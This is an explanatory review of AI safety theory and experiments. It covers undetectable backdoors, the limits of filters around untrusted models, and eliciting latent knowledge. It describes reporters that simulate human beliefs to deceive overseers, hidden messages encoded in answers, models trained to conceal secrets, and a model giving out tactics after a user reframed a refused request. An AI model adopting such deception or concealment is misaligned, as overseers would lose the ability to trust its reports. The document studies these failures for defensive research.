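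Some results about AI depend on cryptographic assumptions, which are stronger than the assumption that P does not equal NP. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattice-based encryption, which many people expect to withstand quantum computers. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack surprised one independent reviewer but would need a machine with more atoms than the observable universe. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz adds that separate, unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic led to official warnings to replace older kinds of encryption. A theorem that depends on one cryptographic assumption is therefore less dependable than one that would hold under any of several.

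### Planted behaviour that no efficient test can find

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it still works but its text is hard to understand. Cryptographers have an exact standard for this, called indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator meets the standard if, for any two programs of the same length that give the same output on every input, no efficient procedure can tell which one a rewritten version came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai proved that such obfuscators exist if several well-studied assumptions hold.

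Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022, under cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no efficient test can detect. For some simple kinds of network, this holds even if the tester can read every weight. The result matters for alignment because people hope to use a network's weights to predict what it will do.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024) examines when backdoors can be detected. In its game, an attacker starts with a function and receives a randomly chosen input, the trigger. The attacker changes the function's output on the trigger while keeping it the same on almost all other inputs. A defender then has to recognise the trigger when it comes up. The random choice gives the defender a chance because the attacker cannot pick an input that suits the attack.

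"Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation" studies an attacker who alters a function so that it behaves differently on a secret input, called the trigger. It proves that a defender with unlimited computing power can detect the trigger if the attacker's changes are rare enough, with the threshold depending on how flexible the class of functions is. With realistic computing power, detection is feasible whenever the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a good copy of any function in it can be learned quickly from examples. The defender runs the altered function on random inputs and trains a fresh copy on the results. Those inputs almost certainly miss the trigger, so the copy behaves on the trigger as the original function did, and its disagreement with the altered function reveals the trigger. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, detection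 is easier than learning.

The negative result assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Under that assumption, no efficient defender succeeds for the class of all programs of feasible size, written as logic circuits. A large enough neural network can imitate any such circuit, so the assumption also implies that no efficient method can protect every possible network.

The negative proofs assume that someone chooses the program in order to hide something, so they do not establish whether ordinary training produces the undetectable cases. Training changes the weights to improve a score, and obfuscating a function would not improve its score because the outputs would stay the same. Known obfuscators also make programs enormously larger. However, weights can be hard to read even when no one intends it, and a system that behaves well only when observed has something like a trigger.

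*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) warns against dismissing contrived constructions. It cites a weakness in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that looked like a theoretical curiosity until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than 60 million dollars. The warning is fair where people search for weaknesses to exploit, but it is less relevant to ordinary training, where nobody is doing so.

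Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces behaviour that is undetectable in this strict sense, and tests could hardly show it, since such behaviour would pass them. The theorems do mean that an organisation that downloads weights from someone it doesn't trust cannot rely on inspection alone and needs some assurance about who trained the model and how. For networks that developers train themselves, the result rules out a detector that works on every network, but not one that uses knowledge of the training. The Alignment Research Center, founded by Christiano, hopes to build roughly this second kind of detector.

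### Filters around an untrusted model

Developers often use filters to block dangerous prompts before they reach the model or dangerous answers before they reach the user. Ball and colleagues consider a filter that cannot examine the model's internal workings and runs much faster than the model. The filter has to accept nearly all harmless prompts, and there are very many of them.

One impossibility theorem states that for any source of harmless prompts, there is some model, and some way of writing harmful prompts for it, that defeats every prompt filter below a certain computational limit, because the filter cannot tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to set but take a known amount of computation to solve. Two further theorems need weaker assumptions and cover slower, more powerful filters, but they require the model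 to cooperate with the malicious users.

Filtering answers has a similar limit. For every model, there is a second model and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers, even if the filter has more computing power than the model.

All these theorems state that a bad model exists. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, yet conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The theorems support only the narrower conclusion that no such filter can make every possible model safe. The theorem about answers also uses a definition of harm tailored to defeat the filter.

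Developers can still use the assumptions to make some practical choices. The theorem does not cover a bank whose customers choose from fifty fixed questions, because the bank's filter can reject everything else. A company that accepts any text and relies on a small filter is much closer to the setting of the proof. It could use a monitor about as capable as the model, but Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then need the untrusted model, and who would align the monitor. One reply is that a developer might trust a system to judge answers without trusting it to act. The developer could also examine the model's internal workings, which the theorems do not rule out.

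*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* looks at ordinary safety training combined with filters. It assumes that safety training makes harmful outputs less likely but never impossible, and that a filter can query the model at most *q* times per prompt before selecting an output. The paper's main proposition is that, under these conditions, the rate of harmful outputs stays above some positive number.

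But that number could be very small. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being harmful and a perfect judge picks the safest of 16, the chosen answer is harmful only once in 10¹⁶ tries. A filter that can return a fixed refusal avoids even that failure. The assumption about training is also easy to satisfy, since a language model typically gives every possible text a nonzero probability.

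The paper's experiments found much higher rates. With the largest model in the main results (120 billion parameters), a simple filter reduced harmful answers from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. A perfect judge choosing among 16 independent answers would have left about one harmful answer in ten billion. So either the filter often failed to recognise harmful answers, or the model gave harmful answers to certain prompts nearly every time. The percentages are rough, because the filter scored answers mainly by keywords and the researchers also used keywords and similar signals to label answers as harmful. The rate still fell from 12% to 9% between 16 and 64 queries, so the researchers overstate the result when they describe it as reaching a plateau.

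The experiments are still useful to a developer deciding how to spend more computing power. Passing more answers through the same weak filter brings diminishing returns, so it is probably better to improve the filter's judgement, let it refuse, or change the model. The paper does not claim that alignment is impossible.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes a stronger claim, adapting Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails. The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits", some of which are true but unprovable. But a guardrail can block a prompt without determining how long such programs are. One that blocked every prompt would stop all the harmful ones, so the conclusion does not follow.

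### Helping defenders without helping attackers

A model that answers questions about security will sometimes help the wrong person. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with Claude Opus 5.5. The model refused to suggest ways of making a coworker unhappy, but when the user said they were the coworker's target and wanted to prepare, it listed the tactics to watch for. Mattsson and colleagues ask whether cleverer advice could help only the sincere user.

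They model the situation as a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The AI system can work out the best strategy for either side, but it can't tell the two apart, so both receive the same advice. The theorem is that three properties cannot all hold:

- The advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker still cannot work out his.
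- The advice is public, and the attacker can interpret it as well as the defender can.

The proof relies on the close relationship between the two strategies. An attacker who knows the defender's best strategy can find which attacks do equally well against it, then solve a set of linear equations for the mix of those attacks that leaves the defender no better reply. Finding the attacker's strategy without knowing the defender's is thought to be harder, at least in the sense that using many processors in parallel would speed it up much less.

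The theorem doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, but that difference in difficulty does. If there were no difference, the attacker could find his strategy without advice, so the AI system's silence would protect nobody. The attacker in the model is also oddly weak, given that an ordinary laptop can solve quite large games of this kind.

Mattsson and colleagues make a more convincing case with a second example, in which a defender divides guards of different strengths between two targets. If P does not equal NP, no efficient method can always decide whether the guards can be split into two groups of equal total strength. If an even split exists, the attacker should choose the first target two-thirds of the time, and otherwise half the time. Any optimal plan for the defender reveals whether an even split exists, so publishing it tells the attacker how often to choose each target.

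The conflict does not arise in every game. In another of their examples, one of four equally likely situations holds, and neither player knows which. If the AI system always announces the situation, the defender's average payoff stays at 1/2. If it announces the situation only in the two cases where the knowledge favours the defender, her average payoff rises to 3/4, even though the attacker also hears the announcement.

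The theorem mostly bears on whether developers should look for perfect public advice or find out who is asking. They can vet users, as some companies already do when they first release a powerful model to approved organisations. A model can also ask follow-up questions that a real target would find easy to answer. Developers could deliberately make the advice less complete, though Mattsson and colleagues expect competition to discourage this. Attackers can lie about their circumstances or behave well for a while, so the value of context depends on what the model can verify and how hard it is to pose as a defender.

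## Eliciting latent knowledge: objections by counterexample

Many of the counterexamples to ELK methods come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose researchers work by inventing them.

### Proposing and refuting

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano describes playing both builder and breaker. He thinks of an algorithm that might align a powerful AI system, then looks for a plausible story in which it leads to "egregious misalignment", where the system strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough for him to drop or change the algorithm. If he can't find one, he fills in more details of the algorithm, which makes failures easier to spot. If every algorithm fails, he tries to combine the stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible, which he would also count as a success.

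Some stories turn out to be inconsistent. For example, Christiano considered a proposal in which people search for a model of the world that they can understand and that also predicts the data well. In his story, the AI system predicts everything by simulating atoms, including those of the computer that stores the data. This is impossible because a computer can't simulate in detail a world that contains the computer itself. But the story still worked with a less detailed model that was also unfamiliar, so he went back to changing the proposal. When the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how compelling a story has to be, Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves otherwise, which he called "a pretty low bar".

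Christiano sets the bar for a counterexample so low because he wants a method that avoids deliberate deception regardless of what neural networks learn, how they generalise and how they change as they grow. Most ways of avoiding deception depend on those facts, but he thinks it should be possible to find one that doesn't. Such a method is a harder target, though searching for it may be easier in some respects. Finding one failure story is often quicker than working out how an algorithm behaves in practice, and simple toy cases are enough. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%.

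ARC acknowledges in *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research* that the approach may miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic networks. A theorist applying the same standard would have rejected the methods that found the shortest route through Sweden, because they may be impractically slow on some other map.

Christiano recommended doing theoretical and empirical work in parallel, and did not mean his refutations to stop experiments. His reason was that he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. Even if theorists found a very good algorithm, he expected it to require orders of magnitude more practical work than theoretical work.

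### Two reporters with the same score

The predictor is the part of the vault's AI system that predicts the camera's video. Christiano and colleagues needed a definite picture of how it works, so they assumed that it uses a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the value of one changes the probabilities of others, as rain makes a wet pavement more likely. They assumed that people reason with a Bayes net too, but one with different variables. A person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point.

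Real networks are much messier than this tidy picture. Christiano and his co-authors accept this, but they would find it odd if a method worked on messy systems and failed on a tidy one. That is reasonable for methods that do not depend on the network's details, but less convincing for a method that relies on some regularity of trained networks that the tidy picture leaves out.

Two kinds of reporter could answer questions about the vault. The direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and converts its position into human terms. The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. They would answer the question "Is the diamond still on its pedestal?" as follows:

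| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it out in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber tapes a photograph over the lens, clumsily, and takes it | A photograph with visible tape | No | No | No |
| The vault's AI system replaces it with a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | None, because people cannot tell | No | Yes |

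Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. Both reporters match the label in the first three cases, so they have the same loss, and a million more cases of the same kinds would not change that. The fourth case would distinguish them, but nobody can reliably label it.

Mistaken labels make the problem worse because training then favours the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose that in one of 1,000 training cases a robber swaps the diamond so skilfully that the person labelling the video answers "yes". The human simulator reproduces the mistake and matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 999. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) makes the same point about a language model trained to stop repeating superstitions. If the trainers mark even one false answer as right, "tell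 the questioner what they believe" fits the marks better than "tell the truth".

Friedl also proves that if the evaluator makes such mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, every agent that performs as well as possible under every change of circumstances ends up simulating the evaluator. Friedl's impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training, but it assumes a training strategy that does not favor any agent over an equally capable one.

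The impossibility theorem depends largely on the assumption that the training strategy is "indifferent", meaning that it might produce any agent with a perfect score. If a simulator has a perfect score, such a strategy might produce one. Real training tends to favour some solutions over others even when their scores are equal, and it could happen to favour honest ones. The theorem therefore leaves developers with two options. They can look for training cases on which the two reporters differ, or they can make training favour the direct translator in some other way.

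### Better training data

Christiano and his co-authors first tried to find cases in which someone knows the truth but an observer of the video would not. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. The observer thinks of three others, sees no sign that any of those was exploited and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives the wrong answer and is penalized.

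The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a better observer:

1. Instead of imitating the actual observer, the reporter works out what a person would conclude after checking for all hundred weaknesses.
2. It therefore detects number 9, along with any other trick that a human operator could plan, and its answers match the labels.
3. Later, the vault's AI system exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. Even the ideal observer would see nothing wrong, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

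The natural response is to teach people about transistors. AI assistants, trained by methods such as debate, could help people learn new science, and operators could then use that knowledge to plan tricks and label the results. Christiano and his co-authors assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and work well. They object that gradient descent, the long series of small adjustments that reduce a network's loss, may need less compute to acquire some kinds of knowledge than any process that people can follow. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take much less compute than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. With about as much compute as the predictor used, the assistants would teach people only part of what it has learned. A reporter that simulated these better-informed people would still give false answers about the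 rest.

If this is right, debate would not solve ELK even if it worked as intended. But the counterexample assumes that a solution must use only slightly more computation than training an ordinary, unaligned system. Christiano and colleagues impose this requirement because they expect strong incentives to build whatever works best, whether or not it is safe. The counterexample is weaker for a developer who can use ten times as much computation, or who is willing to use only plans that people can follow.

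### Penalties meant to favour honesty

If the labels cannot distinguish the two reporters, developers can penalise a reporter for how it works. Training then minimises the loss plus the penalty, and since the losses are equal, it favours the reporter with the smaller penalty.

A penalty on complexity seems promising because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. The breaker's answer is to imagine a larger predictor:

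1. Suppose that a full description of human reasoning takes a billion bits. This stays the same however large the predictor becomes.
2. If the predictor represents the world as ordinary objects, the dictionary might take a million bits. The penalty favours the direct translator.
3. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, the dictionary has to connect "diamond" to atoms through several layers of description, and might take ten billion bits. The penalty now favours the human simulator.

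Christiano and his co-authors concede that the example of the atoms is not very realistic, and that the physical world's finite complexity limits how far it can be extended. But they find it plausible that translation is already complicated for existing networks, whose workings are hard to describe.

A penalty on computation time is harder to defeat. The human simulator has to work through a whole human model of the situation to answer a single question, whereas the predictor has already done most of the direct translator's work. In the counterexample, the predictor has about 10¹³ variables, and the direct translator must consult a great many of them to answer almost any question. If the training cases are fairly easy for a person to reason about, simulating the person takes less time. The builder could respond by choosing harder cases, but some, such as an encrypted message, would defeat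 both reporters and give neither an advantage. Christiano and his co-authors could not rule out that a clever set of training cases would make the direct translator faster than the simulator, and they left this open as a line of research.

Another proposal penalises the reporter for using results that appear late in the predictor's computation. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen tears an hour later. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed that it will happen. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed the tear, which is when a person watching would find out, so the penalty seems to favour honesty.

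A more careful robber reverses this. He first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and he will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the predictor predicts the tampering, the human simulator can answer "yes", because a person watching will never see anything wrong. The direct translator has to wait until the predictor predicts whether he takes the diamond. If such cases help even slightly in training, the reporter may learn to stop as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is.

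An honest reporter is specific to one predictor, whereas a human simulator needs only the video and would work with almost any predictor. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a suspect Chinese translator with a recording in Japanese or Klingon, which would baffle an honest translator but not a fake one. The counterexample is a human simulator that also contains a description of the intended predictor and gives nonsensical answers when attached to any other. The description adds little complexity if the predictor is enormous but simple to describe, like a world of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

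The last proposal compares answers across situations. Two break-ins might be nearly identical, except that the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case looks suspicious, and developers could penalise the mismatch. The counterexample is a reporter that gives whichever answers will pass every consistency check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such answers always exist, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. The difficulty of finding these answers depends mostly on how people think, so if the predictor is complicated enough, finding them may be easier than translating what it knows. They describe this argument as "very far from watertight".

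These counterexamples all assume that translating gets harder as the predictor grows, while simulating a person stays roughly as hard as before. So the penalties may well fail together. But a developer with evidence that translation is easy in a particular kind of network could answer most of the objections at once.

### The 2022 prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose algorithms for ELK. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. ARC then published new counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which made up about 90% of the entries.

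Some entries would reward reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening. If the camera shows the same picture whether or not a thief has taken the diamond, the human simulator gives the same answer in both cases and the direct translator does not. But a reporter can also vary its answers by choosing at random among the situations a person would consider possible, using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers.

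The most popular remedy was to require the answers to be useful to a second AI system, for instance by helping it guess the predictor's internal state. Random answers would not obviously help, but a reporter could hide messages in its choice of words. Contestants responded by limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. ARC's next counterexample used facts that the video does not determine, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. A reporter can give any answers to questions about these facts, and so can use the answers as a code.

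Sam Marks proposed penalising answers that change abruptly when the world changes only a little. In a series of thefts, the robber might put up a fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. What happens in the vault barely changes from one theft to the next, and the direct translator's answers barely change either. The human simulator reports every theft until the screen goes up too fast to see, and then suddenly reports that the diamond is safe. The proposal depends on being able to tell when the world has changed only a little. The predictor might describe the world in sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change to the text but a large change to its meaning. The direct translator's answers would then jump too.

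Another group proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. For a simple enough predictor, honesty might be the easiest policy, and each later reporter would need only a small adjustment to stay honest. ARC notes that many machine learning researchers have a similar hope for ordinary training. Its counterexample is a predictor that begins to use a second, very different way of predicting the world. This new method has little influence on the predictions at first, but an honest reporter immediately needs a new way to translate it into human terms. Adding a human simulator for the new part may be easier, leaving a reporter that is honest about only some things.

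The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treated some of its counterexamples as stronger than others. It gave only honourable mentions to proposals that failed because of hidden messages in the wording, since it thought a reporter could almost always send those. The messages about the moon required what ARC called a substantive additional pessimistic assumption, so proposals that failed only for that reason won prizes. Comparing how much each counterexample assumes is a useful way to rank methods that all fail in the worst case. A method that fails only if the predictor is large and has several unusual features is a better candidate for an experiment than one that fails whenever the predictor is large.

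The contest is some evidence that ELK is hard in the worst case, but less than the number of entries suggests. ARC had already considered most of the approaches and was surprised by how much the entries overlapped, so the 197 proposals contained far fewer independent ideas. The contest also lasted only about two months, whereas experts tried for decades to beat the textbook method for 3SUM before an AI system helped to do it.

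### What the counterexamples establish

For each strategy on the list, someone has described a possible world in which the strategy produces a dishonest reporter or requires too many resources. These counterexamples refute the claim that any of these strategies always works, but they do not show that every strategy fails.

Christiano and his co-authors did not think they had shown ELK to be impossible, so citing their work as proof that it cannot be solved overstates their conclusion. After they had set out all their counterexamples, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. They first thought the core of the problem was finding any training objective that favours the direct translator. By the end, several of their techniques seemed to handle the simplest version of that difficulty, and they were no longer sure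 that any fundamental obstacle remained.

The counterexamples also don't show how often real training would produce a human simulator. The objection to a complexity penalty is equally valid whether this happens in one training run out of a thousand or in 999, but the difference would matter a great deal to a developer. Christiano and his co-authors even find it plausible at first sight that the simplest strategy would work. The predictor already has to understand the situation to predict the video, so translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer questions about it. Experiments can provide evidence about this for current models.

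The counterexample is therefore no reason for a researcher to stop testing a complexity penalty, unless the aim was a guarantee. It does suggest a better experiment, which is to make the predictor larger while keeping the same people labeling its answers, watching for the point at which the honest reporter loses its advantage. Christiano and colleagues wanted their theory to help people decide what to measure and which failures to expect, even if they never found a solution.

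### Disagreements about the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that aligning superintelligent AI is extremely difficult, objected to Christiano's starting point. The first version of *My research methodology* called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange kind of failure. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that such misalignment is the default result of optimising for almost anything. He worried that newcomers would think it happens only if someone adds special code, when nobody could sketch a program that avoids it.

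Christiano changed the wording and explained his point with an analogy. If opening a compressed file makes a computer record every keystroke and send it to a stranger, something has gone wrong that careful programmers should be able to prevent, whatever turns out to be true about compression. He agreed that this kind of failure may be the default without precautions. But he did not accept that what happens by default when optimising for almost anything must also happen by default when people try to build useful AI.

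The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because a failure can be both normal and preventable, as many security flaws are. The analogy is also a fair reason to look for a worst-case solution, but it provides little support for odds of 25–50%. Programmers know quite precisely what a decompression program should never do, whereas nobody can yet describe a dishonest answer in terms of a network's weights.

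Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a different objection to ELK. He argued that an AI system might suddenly gain abilities from something other than gradient descent, much as human technology grew through culture rather than genes. The reporter could then quickly become unable to read the system's concepts, and would stop working just as the system became dangerous.

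Christiano answered that this was too vague to help. He wanted a description of the computation the system might be performing, so he could check whether a reporter would keep up with it. He considered several candidates, including systems that search for plans internally, deliberately improve their own ways of thinking, or design new algorithms. He thought some of these posed real problems, but he found none that would defeat the whole approach. He also acknowledged that Soares could reasonably make the same complaint about ARC's hopes for solving ELK.

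Another commenter thought that Christiano was assuming away the hardest part. If the main difficulty is stating the problem clearly, a method that deals only with clearly stated failures will miss it, along with any failure that nobody has thought of. Christiano replied that a failure can be concrete without being formal. He would take a general worry more seriously if it summed up a pattern in how particular proposals had failed, but he said existing proposals failed for more basic reasons than the one Soares described.

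Christiano's demand is reasonable to make of anyone who wants to stop a line of research, because a worry that applies equally to every method doesn't help researchers choose between them. But the commenter was right about the limits of the game. It can reject a method that would have worked in practice, or pass one that fails in a way nobody imagined. Christiano hoped at best that a surviving algorithm would have some convincing arguments behind it and several years of failed attempts to find a flaw. He did not expect a proof of safety, and experiments might still reveal a flaw after all that.

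## Eliciting latent knowledge: what experiments have shown

The counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator, and experiments can test whether it does. A fair test requires a model with correct latent knowledge about some questions its supervisors have mislabeled, because the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever the labels are right. The experimenters also need to know the correct answers to grade the reporter, and they have to keep those answers out of its training.

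Experimenters usually cannot grade answers to questions that no person can answer, so most researchers deliberately weaken the supervision instead. For example, they train the reporter only on easy questions, or on labels from a weaker model, and withhold the correct answers to the rest.

### Looking for truth without labels

A method that uses no labels cannot copy the mistakes in them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced such a method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It searches a language model's activations, the numbers its units produce partway through a computation, for a pattern that obeys the logic of truth:

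1. Each yes-or-no question becomes two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. The model processes both statements, and the researchers record its activations. They subtract the average for all the "Yes" statements or all the "No" statements, so that the last word itself stands out less.
3. A probe, which is a simple formula with adjustable weights, turns the activations into probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ that the two statements are true.
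4. Training adjusts the weights to make (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)² as small as possible on average.

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, and the second penalises uncertainty. A probe that always gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while one that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025.

Averaged over ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. Burns and his co-authors also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of each prompt. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

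In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues then proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without tracking truth. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever a question contains the letter k, and do the reverse whenever it doesn't. Its loss would be zero, the lowest possible. The same holds for any other property that a question either has or lacks. The theorem does not establish which probe training would find.

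One experiment tested CCS probes on film reviews with a 70-billion-parameter model. Each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Many probes sorted the prompts perfectly by that word, and their accuracy at judging whether the review was favourable fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of a fictional expert whom everyone copies, and the probes reported her opinion instead of the tone of the review. In a third experiment, the prompt only explained that a character always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answers about companies, though they did well on other topics.

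A probe that reports what a character believes closely resembles a human simulator. Farquhar and his co-authors expect the problem to persist in better methods, because representing the beliefs of many groups of people helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent. But they planted the opinions in their experiments themselves. They also acknowledge that the probe in the second experiment may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. A probe trained on correct labels worked well in every experiment, so the model's activations did contain the information needed to identify the correct answers.

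More recent unsupervised methods have the same weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. It did no better than guessing when the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, since nothing in the model connects the sun with quality. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods on political statements. Most of the methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the statement was true.

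Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets in which 99% of the examples were harmless, and they tried questions with no factual answer, on which a good method should be unsure. No method reliably did well, including a probe trained on easy labelled questions, and combining methods helped only partly. The theoretical objection predicted the results well here, and a researcher who relies on consistency alone to find the truth should change the method.

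### Models that give wrong answers on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that make known errors. They fine-tuned eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each model answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt but makes a systematic mistake when the name is Bob, such as accepting a sum only when the first digit is one too high.

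The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice's name, then tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob's. During training, "this is true" and "the model will say this" gave the same labels, so a probe could learn either. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best kind of probe scored 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, so the best probe recovered about three-quarters of the gap between those two scores.

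A network computes in layers. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. The researchers chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as possible on Alice's easy questions. A developer could use the same rule without knowing any of the hidden answers.

The probes also recovered more of the gap in more capable models. This trend is mildly encouraging, because the counterexamples to ELK methods predict that translation eventually gets harder as the predictor grows. However, the models tested were small by current standards, and Bob's mistakes follow simple rules. A probe might confuse the truth with a full simulation of a person's beliefs much more easily than with a rule like "add one to the first digit".

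Mallen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on measurement tampering, by Fabien Roger and others (2023), that is closer to the diamond in the vault. Roger's group trained models on several measurements that stand in for an outcome, as the camera's picture does for the diamond. They trained probes and other reporters only on cases in which the measurements were accurate, then tested whether these could predict the real outcome in other cases. The group had not trained the models on the real outcome itself, which makes the set-up more natural. It also makes a failure harder to interpret, because the model may never have known the outcome.

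### Strong models with weak supervisors

In 2023 Collin Burns and others proposed weak-to-strong generalisation, another way to imitate the future problem. They trained a strong model only on a weaker model's answers. The strong model could have matched those answers best by learning to reproduce the weaker model's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that a GPT-4-level model supervised by a GPT-2-level model instead recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them.

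Theorists disagree about why. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) discusses the hypothesis that the weak labels draw out concepts the strong model already has, as supporters of ELK would hope. Other explanations depend on training conditions, such as stopping before the strong model has had time to absorb the weak model's errors. If early stopping is the main reason, the good result could disappear with longer training, and a developer would need to know when to stop without having the correct answers.

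Some of the weak model's errors do get through. *Trust Functions* (2026) reduces them by predicting which of the weak model's labels are correct and discarding the rest. In tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, training on the remaining labels worked as well as training on correct ones, and sometimes better. This method is useful where the weak model's mistakes are predictable, but it would not help with the fact about transistors in the vault example, where every human label of a certain kind is wrong and nobody knows it.

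Weak models may also be a poor substitute for human supervisors. Little in a language model's training would teach it the particular mistakes of GPT-2, but that training includes an enormous amount of text that reflects human beliefs. The model may therefore learn to imitate a human supervisor much more easily than a weak model.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a rare test that uses human labels on a task where the model is much better than people. The task is to guess from a blog post whether a man or a woman wrote it. The correct answers are on record, so the researchers could mark the results without relying on human judgement. Neither prompting the model with people's unreliable guesses nor the training that companies give their commercial models brought out its full ability. Human labels therefore held the model back, as one would expect from the ELK objection,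 but the test does not establish that the model was simulating what people believe.

### Models that conceal what they know

By 2025 researchers were training models to hide particular facts and then trying to extract them. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues made three families of such models for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The second follows instructions hidden in a code called Base64 without disclosing them. The third has learned the user's gender, which affects its advice, but denies knowing it. A smaller model, acting as an auditor, then tries to guess the secret.

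The most effective technique was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This succeeded more than 90% of the time with the hidden instructions and the user's gender, but seldom with the secret word. Tools that read activations also helped, though less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret in its activations.

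Those tools looked much better at finding the secret word in an earlier draft. The models in that draft were trained almost entirely on material related to the secret, which left unusually clear traces in their activations. Mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation removed this artificial advantage. Anyone who judges an ELK method by its success on a specially trained model should check for the same problem.

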